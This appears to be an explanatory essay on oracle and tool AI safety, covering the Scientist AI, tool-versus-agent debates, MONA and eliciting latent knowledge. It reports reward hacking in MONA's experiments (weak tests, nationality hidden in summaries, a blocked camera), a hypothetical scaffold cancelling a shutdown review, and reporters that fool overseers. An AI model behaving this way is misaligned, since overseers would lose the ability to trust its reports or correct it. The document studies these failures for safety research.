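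A second component, the Explainer, proposes facts that might matter to a question, such as whether a bank facing a run is insolvent and whether most of its deposits are insured. The predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over the possibilities. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare this to a powerful but untrusted prover working with a limited but trustworthy checker. The system can tolerate an Explainer that is sometimes misleading or self-serving, as long as the predictor judges its proposals neutrally.

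### What the training must not reward

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the team's World Cup results. The player could make a prediction come true by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. Consequence-invariant training is meant to ensure that a predictor never gains from doing anything similar. No part of the training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for what its answers cause once people have them, whether developers have observed those effects, predict them or merely want them.

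The rule forbids reinforcement learning on the results of published forecasts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for its future accuracy might lie now to get more computing power, which would help it make better predictions later.

It also forbids developers from using results after deployment to choose between the several model versions they usually save during training. They may compare the versions on the fixed data, but choosing by the accuracy of published forecasts could favour self-fulfilling forecasts of bank runs, as in the earlier example of the two newspapers.

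A strict rule against selecting predictors for the consequences of their answers creates a difficulty for hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend judging a medical model by what happens to patients, because accuracy checks can miss the harm it does. Developers would break the rule if they used a trial of patient outcomes to choose between versions of the predictor. They could still use the results to change the scaffold's rules, or record them as observations in a larger dataset for a later training run. Later predictors would then learn from a world that earlier ones had influenced, but training would reward them only for explaining that world.

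Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. If two possible futures are mirror images, and neither the past nor the starting assumptions favour either one, swapping them must swap the predictor's answers. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. Any forecast that puts its chance of moving right between 25% and 75% comes true if published.

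Without the symmetry, a predictor could lead the marker to a chosen point, such as +10, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was left of that point and 25% whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be accurate. The symmetry prevents this because a 75% forecast at +5 requires a 25% forecast at −5, and the predictor would have to forecast 75% at both. It still allows the predictor to lead the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

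A bank's survival and its collapse are not mirror images in this sense, because past evidence usually makes one more likely than the other. The mathematical rule is therefore much less informative about a bank run. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical rule is hard to test from a model's answers, and that its exact relationship to the plain rule about training signals needs more study.

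### Treating a forecast as an action

The predictor still needs to know how its answers could change events. But a published 90% chance of a bank run may both frighten depositors and be a sign that the newspaper has found something wrong with the bank. To separate the effect from the evidence, Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an intervention, written do(published forecast = q). The predictor imagines that someone set the number to q. This changes what it expects depositors to do, but not its view of whether the bank was sound beforehand.

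According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the training questions ask how likely an event would be if the system gave the answer q, for different values of q. Each question has one answer, so the predictor never has to choose between forecasts that would each come true. They say getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which forecasts influence results, and adding the outcomes to the training data.

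The scaffold then looks for a forecast that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it:

q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q)).

Here y is the event and x is the background information. This is the fixed-point condition f(p) = p, with the predictor's estimate in place of the real response function. In the newspaper's bank example, a predictor that understood the depositors would lead the scaffold to the three fixed points found earlier: 10%, 60% and 90%.

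Small errors in the predictor can grow at this stage. If it overstated the chance of a run by two percentage points whatever the newspaper printed, the lowest number to meet the condition would be about 13.8% instead of 10%. Publishing that number would make the real chance about 11.8%.

### Who chooses among the correct forecasts?

When several forecasts meet the condition, the scaffold must choose by an explicit rule that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues allow rules based on how closely a forecast meets the condition or on how much harm the predictor expects from it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest ignoring consequences and picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future", which could mean the one closest to even odds. These rules give different results for the bank:

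| Rule for choosing | Forecast selected |
|---|---|
| Smallest gap between the forecast and the resulting chance | Tie between 10%, 60% and 90% |
| Closest to even odds | 60% |
| Lowest chance of a run | 10% |

The neutral-sounding rule makes a run six times as likely as the rule that accounts for harm. An investor who had bet against the bank could write a rule that selects the 90% forecast, which would be just as accurate. So people have to make the value judgement that oracles were supposed to avoid. The advantage is that the judgement is in a written rule that an auditor can read, not hidden inside a trained model, and it doesn't alter the predictor's estimates of what each forecast would cause.

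If no forecast meets the condition, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the one that comes closest. This could be disastrous in the riverside town, where the mayor orders an evacuation only if the forecast is above 50% and no forecast is correct. Publishing exactly 50% misses the real chance by 30 points, while publishing slightly more misses it by about 40. The scaffold would therefore publish 50%, and the mayor would not order an evacuation.

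The scaffold also has a risk check called the guardrail. Designers describe a harmful event. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how likely that event would be with and without releasing the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the scaffold gives no prediction.

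Suppose the harmful event is a bank run, which has a 20% chance of happening if the newspaper prints no forecast, and the scaffold blocks any forecast that would more than double the odds of a run. It would block the 60% forecast, which multiplies the odds by six, and allow the 10% forecast, which lowers them. If the chance without a forecast were only 3%, even the 10% forecast would more than triple the odds, so the scaffold would block both forecasts and the newspaper would print nothing.

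The check assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where it isn't need separate analysis. The flood is one of these situations, and if the town would also stay at home without a forecast, publishing 50% passes the check because it does no more harm than silence.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The guardrail relies on the same predictor it is meant to check. A predictor that consistently underestimated harm could let dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They prove that, under their assumptions,

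chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped into bands with similar training loss, and R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction in any band.

Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training. If training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the upper limit would be 100%, which is no reassurance. The proof only adds up the bands, so the argument depends on whether the starting fraction and the multiplier are both small.

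Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would usually require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous messages. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

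They call the calculation illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single misconception, such as not recognising that a certain style of flattery is harmful, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in 10,000 had that misconception, R_shell would be at least one in 10,000, however many messages the plan required. Neural networks use the same internal settings to answer many questions, so related mistakes are likely to occur together.

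The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards the harm, so it could make dangerous predictors more common only by accident. That could still happen if the flattery looks harmless in most of the training data, because a predictor that misjudges it may also be easier to train.

Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. A random network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one, so researchers can't just sample networks from the low-loss bands that matter. They could search for dangerous predictors with a loss similar to a trained model's. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

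Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler argument that doesn't need the bound. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, so if the posterior is safe to use with the guardrail, the fully trained predictor should be too. The bound is meant to cover imperfect predictors during training.

Both arguments assume that honest answers are safe when people use many of them. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so risks that look harmless individually can build up. If each of 1,000 answers multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.01, together they would multiply the odds by about 21,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%.

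The theorem also defines danger by the posterior rather than by what would really happen, so if the data contains no sign of a hazard, a predictor that leads people into it can count as safe. The paper doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, from people who misuse a working predictor, or from agents built on top of one. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or starting assumptions to cause harm.

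It also does not cover several predictors interacting. If two newspapers used such systems, the right forecast for each would depend on what the other published. One system's scaffold might also choose the lowest chance of a run, while the other's chose the number closest to even odds.

### Could it develop goals anyway?

Dung and Mai (2025) reviewed the original proposal in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, before the safety theorem existed. They suggest that agency might emerge naturally, "perhaps even almost inevitably", in sufficiently capable systems. Even a system without goals could be dangerous if people misused its abilities. They still consider the design promising, because removing agency would also prevent a system from pretending to share people's goals.

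Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor pursuing a hidden goal would have to make coordinated errors, which raise the training loss, and that training does not reward it for achieving that goal. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to follow a long plan. If it reaches its answer through the Explainer, people can inspect the statements it relied on. But a network may hold beliefs that it never expresses in words, and Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

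There is a strong case that this training removes one known reason for a predictor to steer events, but a much weaker case that no other reason can appear. Gradient descent finds whatever internal methods reduce the loss, and nobody knows whether a very capable predictor would plan internally in order to predict people who plan. Such planning might remain a tool for answering questions, or it might start to influence the answers.

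Dai's worry about simulations is harder to answer with training rules, because the posterior itself might assign some probability to a hostile agent controlling the data. Bengio and colleagues reply that operators could find such an explanation by asking the predictor how it accounts for the data. They also expect the explanation to raise the estimated risk, which would lead the guardrail to withhold answers. The guardrail helps if the agent would cause a harm that the designers have described, but a false profit forecast might not count as one.

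### Can it learn causes without acting?

Scientists often do experiments because observations alone don't show what causes what. If newspapers have printed a high chance of a run only for banks that were already in trouble, it's hard to tell from past records how depositors would react to the same forecast for a healthy bank. A system that never acts might therefore be unable to answer the questions that the consistency condition depends on.

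Bengio replies that the predictor can learn from the actions of others. Its data can include experiments and records of what happened when people or AI agents acted. It can also estimate how much an experiment would reveal, so a scaffold could propose useful experiments and reject harmful ones. The results would go into the data for the next training run.

This gives the predictor experimental evidence, but the right experiment may not exist. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the past equally well, the system should average their predictions and have no drive to find out which is right. For the bank, the predictor might then give a wide range of possible reactions to a 60% forecast. Narrowing the range would require newspapers to publish some forecasts for reasons unrelated to the banks' health, and people may not allow this when a forecast can cause a run.

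Exact Bayesian calculations are also far too large for any computer. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor only has to approximate them, and that operators can leave a safety margin. For example, if the largest acceptable risk is 5% and the predictor's estimates may be off by two percentage points, the scaffold should release an answer only when the estimate is below 3%. But operators need to know how large the errors can be to set this margin. The paper leaves measuring the error from limited computation to future work, and its guarantees concern average accuracy, so the predictor could still be badly overconfident on rare questions.

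### Would anyone build it?

Dung and Mai consider the central weakness of the proposal to be that systems trained this way would be less capable. They expect the gap with ordinary systems to be substantial for the foreseeable future, so companies would have strong reasons to use something else. They suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less pressure to keep up with competitors, might be better placed to try it.

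Bengio doesn't expect the Scientist AI to lose capability. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said it could use the same network designs, computing methods and raw text as current models, and developers would change only the training objective and how they prepare the data. He thinks its structured reasoning might even make it more capable. But the mathematical guarantees require training a model from scratch, and Bengio said that training a full-sized one would cost billions of dollars. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for more.

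It would be cheaper to continue training an existing language model with the new data and objective. This would lose the guarantees but might still make the model more honest. LawZero wants to start by using such a model, or a small one trained from scratch, to monitor other companies' agents. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe the predictor as one safeguard among several, alongside ordinary software controls, independent checks and human approval.

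LawZero has not yet reported results showing that the approach works. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's statement announcing the paper, describes only proposed tests. Lu and Bengio give no test results either.

Bengio mentioned one early finding in the interview. When LawZero gave openly available models a little extra training on anything, most of them did worse on standard benchmarks. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. This makes it harder to measure how much the new method reduces a model's ability, because a lower score might not reflect a real loss.

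LawZero plans two kinds of comparison. One would train models with fewer than about ten billion internal settings from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would continue training a larger existing model and measure whether it deceives people less as training proceeds. Neither would directly test whether a predictor steers events. Researchers could test that by giving both kinds of model the navigation-app test described earlier and checking whether only the ordinary one distorts its forecast.

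## Is asking for a plan safer than letting the AI carry it out?

A mayor can ask an oracle for a forecast ("How likely are drownings this week?"), a conditional forecast ("How likely would they be if we evacuated the town?"), or a plan ("How can we prevent drownings?"). When she asks about an evacuation, she already has an action in mind and knows roughly what it involves. When she asks for a plan, the oracle has to search through possible actions for one that it predicts will work.

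The search favours whatever best achieves the stated goal, including actions with side effects that nobody thought to rule out. Suppose that 1,000 of a million possible plans work through some harmful shortcut. A mayor who picks a plan at random and asks the oracle about it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking a harmful one. But if the harmful plans achieve the goal better than all the others, an oracle asked for the best plan will recommend one of them.

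### The case for tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky argued that advice would still be much safer than action. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the institute where Yudkowsky worked. The institute hoped to give a very powerful AI safe goals. Karnofsky thought such a project had a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even with an excellent team, and that the institute had overlooked the simpler option of an AI that only gives advice.

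Karnofsky's model for a "tool AI" was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool AI would likewise calculate which action scores highest on some measure, then explain the calculation, including the likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can replace the execution with an explanation. He saw no reason for the explanation to be deceptive, since the program isn't designed to maximise anything through its report.

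In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objects that this description leaves four difficult parts unspecified: working out what the user wants, predicting the results of actions, searching for good plans, and explaining the one it finds. No program can check every possible action, so its recommendation depends on how it searches as well as on the goal. People may also not understand the explanation. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a move would be a tree of billions of positions. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as the program predicts.

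In his reply, he also borrows a commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that death is certain and close, which would end the disease at no cost, so it gives that answer.

### Good to carry out, or good to propose?

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had different programs in mind. A program can score a plan by what would happen if people carried it out, or by what would happen once they heard it. A commenter on Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* drew this distinction. It matters, for example, if a hospital's managers ask for a plan to cut the average recorded waiting time.

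| Plan as the managers hear it | Real cut (minutes) | Recorded cut (minutes) | Chance of approval | Expected recorded cut from proposing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more nurses | 30 | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Open on Sundays | 20 | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Start the clock 50 minutes later | 0 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| "Streamline registration" (the same change to the clock) | 0 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

A program that ranks plans by their recorded results would recommend starting the clock later. If it describes this bad plan plainly, the managers will probably reject it and ask a better question. A program that ranks proposals by the effects of making them would present the same plan as a way to "streamline registration", because the managers are most likely to approve that wording. So would a program that developers had trained only on the managers' approval.

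Karnofsky's tool ranks plans by their results. But developers who train a model on people's ratings of its advice are selecting for advice that people approve of.

Even an honest ranking is useful only if the plans are described well. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong points out that an effective plan would rarely have a label as clear as "start the clock later". It would be a long list of steps, such as funding one laboratory and emailing a certain politician, so people would have to judge it from the program's summary. Asking for more summaries wouldn't help, because people wouldn't know what the summaries left out.

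Armstrong also considers plans that people could abandon halfway. If a plan's early steps are obviously terrible, people will stop, so a program that accounts for this will give the plan a low score. This scoring protects people from crude plans, but favours plans that they won't want to stop until it is too late. He concludes that a tool is slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the danger lies in the search for a plan. A weak search finds only the kinds of plan its designers expect, while a powerful one also finds "creative" plans that meet the stated goal in ways the designers would hate. The program may also have to plan how to search, and before anyone has seen a recommendation, it could determine that it needs more computing power.

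### How the predictions turned out

Karnofsky expected general AI to arrive as tools, and the first chatbots that could discuss almost any subject fitted his description fairly well. They had learned mainly to predict text, and they did nothing until somebody typed a question. However, the separation he relied on, between making a plan and executing it, also makes it easy to add execution back. By 2026, developers were using the same models to answer questions and to run agents that write software and operate computers.

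Working out what a user means, one of Yudkowsky's four difficult parts, has become routine for ordinary requests, but explaining a plan truthfully has not. He was also right that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix automatically, because getting human advice would take more effort than the advice was worth.

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents would displace tools because people want results more than advice, and because a system that can choose what to read, test and compute will learn more than one that can't. The spread of agents supports the economic argument. The argument about learning is harder to judge, since models gained many abilities from predicting text before developers trained them heavily on actions. Gwern writes that the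 danger of planning inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that the best plan for almost any goal would use the AI, since it is the operator's most capable resource. A tool might therefore recommend turning itself into an agent, or arrange for people to keep consulting it and following its advice. In practice, developers built agents without a tool recommending it.

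### Four steps from adviser to agent

Karnofsky wrote his tool out as a short program, which Yudkowsky's reply reprints. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, keeps the action with the best score, and reports it. Replacing "report" with "execute" and running the program repeatedly produces an agent.

Suppose the owner of an online shop has a model that does nothing but answer questions, and writes a scaffold that does the following each morning:

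1. Ask the model for some actions the shop could take.
2. Ask it to forecast this month's profit under each action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest forecast.
4. Add the day's results to the record, and start again the next morning.

One morning the model gives these forecasts:

| Action | Forecast profit this month |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | $20,000 |
| Cut prices by 10% | $21,500 |
| Email past customers | $22,000 |
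| Close the telephone line for returns | $24,000 |

The scaffold closes the telephone line because customers who can't get through don't get refunds. Every forecast may be honest, and the model would have predicted the angry customers if anyone had asked about them. The model has no stake in the shop's profit, and the pursuit of profit comes entirely from step 3.

Changing the question can lead the scaffold to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose the owner has it ask about profit over the whole year, assuming that the same procedure keeps choosing the shop's actions. The model forecasts $300,000 if the scaffold keeps running and $250,000 if the owner switches it off, and it gives a 20% chance that the owner will do so after reading the complaints at tomorrow's review. The year's expected profit is then 0.8 × $300,000 + 0.2 × $250,000 = $290,000. If the scaffold can cancel the review, the forecast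 for that action is $300,000, so the scaffold will choose it over any action that adds less than $10,000 to the expected profit.

The owner asked this system for accurate forecasts over a long enough period and took the action with the highest forecast. Nobody gave the system a drive to preserve itself. A more honest forecaster wouldn't help, since a dishonest one might have hidden that cancelling the review was profitable. The owner could forbid cancelling the review, but only after thinking of that possibility.

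### When a person approves every recommendation

The owner could have the scaffold email its recommendation to a manager instead of acting on it. If the manager always clicks "approve", the shop still closes its telephone line, just a few minutes later. This change makes the shop safer only if the manager rejects some bad recommendations.

Whether asking for a plan is safer depends partly on how much time people have to check it. A manager who receives 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each would take more than ten people. Gwern expects users to check even less as they come to trust a tool, until they follow its answers without thinking.

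Karnofsky suggested that developers could drop particular human review steps once experience showed that they worked as intended. He was discussing how a tool collects data, but an organisation could easily apply the same policy to the tool's recommendations. The policy handles frequent mistakes reasonably well but rare ones poorly. Suppose that one recommendation in 10,000 would do serious harm. A manager who reviews the first 300 has a 97% chance of seeing no harmful ones, but 300 good recommendations in a row only make it unlikely that more than about 1% are bad. If the organisation then lets software carry out 1,000 recommendations a day unread, it can expect a harmful one about every ten days.

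People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes by the opposing human, including slips of the mouse. But chess has a clear score, which is the same for the person and the program. Someone who can't improve a program's chess moves might still notice that the plan for the hospital doesn't shorten anyone's wait.

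### Approving each step without waiting for results

Developers could instead change what they reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action earns credit for everything that follows from it, so a model can learn to set up a reward several steps ahead, even by a route its developers would never approve. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method that removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", and the reward for each step is

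score for the step itself + overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

The overseer, which can be a person or another model, estimates how much each step will help without seeing what it leads to. Training then treats each step separately. The model can still learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer expects to help.

The Google DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a piece of software and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. It got high rewards, but its code did poorly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA got lower rewards but wrote better code.

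In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always gave the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow gave it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it highlighted the "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the applicant had very little disposable income. A second model that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged any. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

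The third was a simple grid game in which the player is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so a player who blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Using the original team's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network blocked the camera in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA. The original team found that cheating returned when training gave each move credit for results further ahead.

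### Where step-by-step approval fails

MONA works only if the overseer's estimate doesn't depend on real results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a second model, which was not being trained, and used the quality of that model's loan decision as the estimate. The first model soon learned to hide nationality in the summary in a form that the second model used without recognizing it.

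Farquhar and colleagues warn that a very accurate forecaster could cause the same problem. If the overseer used a prediction market to estimate how well each summary would work, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick. A forecaster who sees less than the traders can therefore be a safer judge of the summaries.

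The method also doesn't prevent single steps that look good but aren't. The researchers prove that their model has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it can still have an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a person believe that an action will turn out well. This limits MONA's usefulness for advice. If an operator approves an oracle's forty-page plan all at once, the whole plan is a single step, and training rewards the oracle for making it persuasive. The researchers recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. For a plan, that could mean approving one page at a time, though individually harmless pages can still add up to a harmful plan.

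The overseer also has to be good enough to teach the player something useful. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the player never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the longest runs had 3,072 steps and the original experiment had about a million. The run is weak evidence about safety, because a player that usually fails at everything would also fail to block the camera.

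### Side effects, alternatives and a separate forecaster

An operator can also ask for more than a recommendation. *Superintelligence* suggests that a genie could predict the main results of a command and wait for confirmation before carrying it out, and Karnofsky's tool would list other actions that scored well. In the shop example, a forecast of complaints alongside the profit forecast would have been enough to save the telephone line.

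This works only for side effects the operator thinks to ask about. An open request for "anything else I should know" depends on the model's judgement of what matters, which is also the problem with the summary. A list of alternatives can also be less varied than it looks. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines asking for ways to prevent human suffering and getting a long list of ways to kill everybody, each with a different weapon. He still considers such a list worthwhile, because it shows people that they have asked for the wrong thing before anyone acts on the answer.

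The operator could have a separate forecaster check the plan, much as the Scientist AI's guardrail checks answers. This forecaster would predict what would happen if people carried out the plan, and would gain nothing from their approval. Many plans are easier to judge than to invent, so the checker might not need to be as capable as the planner. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* similarly suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate. A lie would then go undetected only if they all happened to tell the same one. An honest mistake that they had all learned from the same data could still go undetected.

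The check becomes much weaker if the planner can try again. If the forecaster misses one harmful plan in a hundred, a planner that submits a single harmful plan has a 1% chance of getting it through. A planner that privately tests 500 such plans and submits one that passes has a 99.3% chance, assuming the forecaster's errors are independent. Using the forecaster's verdicts as a training reward has a similar effect, because training then favours plans that exploit the forecaster's mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. An operator who wants to rely on the check should therefore keep its verdicts out of the planner's search and training, and should investigate a rejected plan rather than just ask for another.

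Experiments have directly tested one of these safeguards, MONA, but only on two-step tasks and a small game. The support for previews, lists of alternatives and separate forecasters comes from argument rather than experiment.

### What it costs to stay with advice

The most obvious drawback of having a person approve each plan is delay. Suppose a decision takes ten minutes of computing and ten minutes of a person's attention. A model that works ten times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11. Removing the person as well cuts it to one minute. As models get faster, the person accounts for more of the delay, so people will be more tempted to automate approval. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would lose to firms that didn't.

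An adviser also can't test its ideas. A model debugging a program can only suggest a fix and wait for someone to try it, while an agent can run the program, see the fix fail and try another. Gwern argues that an agent can always do at least as well as an adviser, because it can choose to only give advice.

This holds only for the measure the agent is pursuing. In the coding experiment, ordinary training produced higher reward but worse code. If the measure leaves out something important, giving the agent more freedom to pursue that measure can make the results worse, and an approval step that lowers the score may be working as intended.

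Restrictions rule out some good ideas as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still catch most of their tricks. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, which weakens that advice.

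Requiring a person's approval is much more practical for some decisions than for others. A ten-minute review would ruin a trade that lasts a fraction of a second but would hardly matter in the design of a dam. Approval is also more valuable when nobody can reverse the action. A company could let software adjust prices within limits but still require a person to read any plan that closes a service or changes how the software is supervised.

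A company that sticks to giving advice may still lose business to one that doesn't. Karnofsky considered a version of this objection in which developers rush to build agents to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply shows that competition is a problem for every safety method, but not that companies would keep building advice-only tools despite it. If they lose a lot of business by sticking to advice, they are unlikely to continue unless their customers, insurers or governments make their competitors do the same.

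## How can operators tell whether a report matches what the system expects or intends?

A manager who approves plans relies on the oracle's description of each one, and a mayor who acts on forecasts relies on the oracle's numbers. The designs covered so far try to remove an oracle's reasons for distorting its answers, but an operator using one still can't tell from an answer alone whether it is honest. Comparing the answer with the facts doesn't settle this, because the oracle may have been honestly mistaken or may have given a dishonest answer that happened to be right.

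### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary vault, where an AI operates many machines to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video they would rate highest.

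Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, can look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. To predict what the camera would show, the predictor must have taken into account that the picture would be false. This is latent knowledge, which the system uses but doesn't report.

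The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't label the hard cases correctly, so they train the reporter on cases simple enough to be sure about, including clumsy tampering, and hope that it will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the information inside the predictor into words. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

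| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief visibly takes it | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, so both reporters have the same loss and nobody knows which one gradient descent would find. Mistakes in the labels make training favour the dishonest reporter. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and the same trick fools them in 20. The direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels and the human simulator with none, so the simulator has the lower loss.

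The human simulator has learned to answer a slightly different question from the one people meant to ask, though neither reporter has any motive to deceive. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a stronger planner could find ways around those too.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves two theorems about this worry. If the person or program grading the answers makes mistakes in a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible in all conditions will copy the grader instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that copies the grader. The results also apply to predictors that aren't agents, including Bengio's Scientist AI, which partly addresses the problem by separating claims from facts.

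The second theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how often. It also assumes that developers judge the system purely by its answers and that training does not favour any one of several equally capable systems. If gradient descent does favour the direct translator, perhaps because the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs, training could succeed. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have either made significant progress or understood why the problem was hard. The theorems help explain why it is hard but do not solve it.

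An oracle that answers questions about banks could fail in the same way. If its developers train it on auditors' verdicts, it may learn to report what an auditor would conclude instead of whether the bank is insolvent. A forecast is easier to check, because developers can see whether a bank suffered a run by Friday, whatever the auditors believed. If they score a forecaster on such outcomes, copying people's mistakes won't improve its score.

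### What past forecasts can show

To check calibration, an operator collects the questions on which the oracle gave a probability of about 70% and counts how many of the events happened. It takes roughly a hundred resolved questions to tell a real rate of 60% from 70% with any confidence, because at a real rate of 60%, chance alone typically moves the count by about five in a hundred.

Good calibration doesn't show that the oracle has reported everything it knows. Suppose it has worked out which ten of 100 banks will fail, but gives all 100 a 10% chance of failing. Ten fail, so its calibration is perfect. Its average penalty under the quadratic score is 0.09 per bank, whereas reporting what it knew would have reduced the penalty to zero. But an operator who didn't know that a better forecast was possible would see nothing wrong, and comparing the oracle with other forecasters would reveal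 the omission only if one of them knew as much.

The check is also slow, because live questions can take months or years to resolve (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*). Researchers therefore often test models on questions that have already resolved, and try to limit each model to what people knew at an earlier date.

Answers leak into these tests in several ways, including through the date by which the questions had resolved. For example, someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knew it was being tested in 2025 could deduce that the answer was no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this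 way.

Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, put the city's Institute of Virology near the top, although the institute became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. These leaks make a model look better at forecasting than it is.

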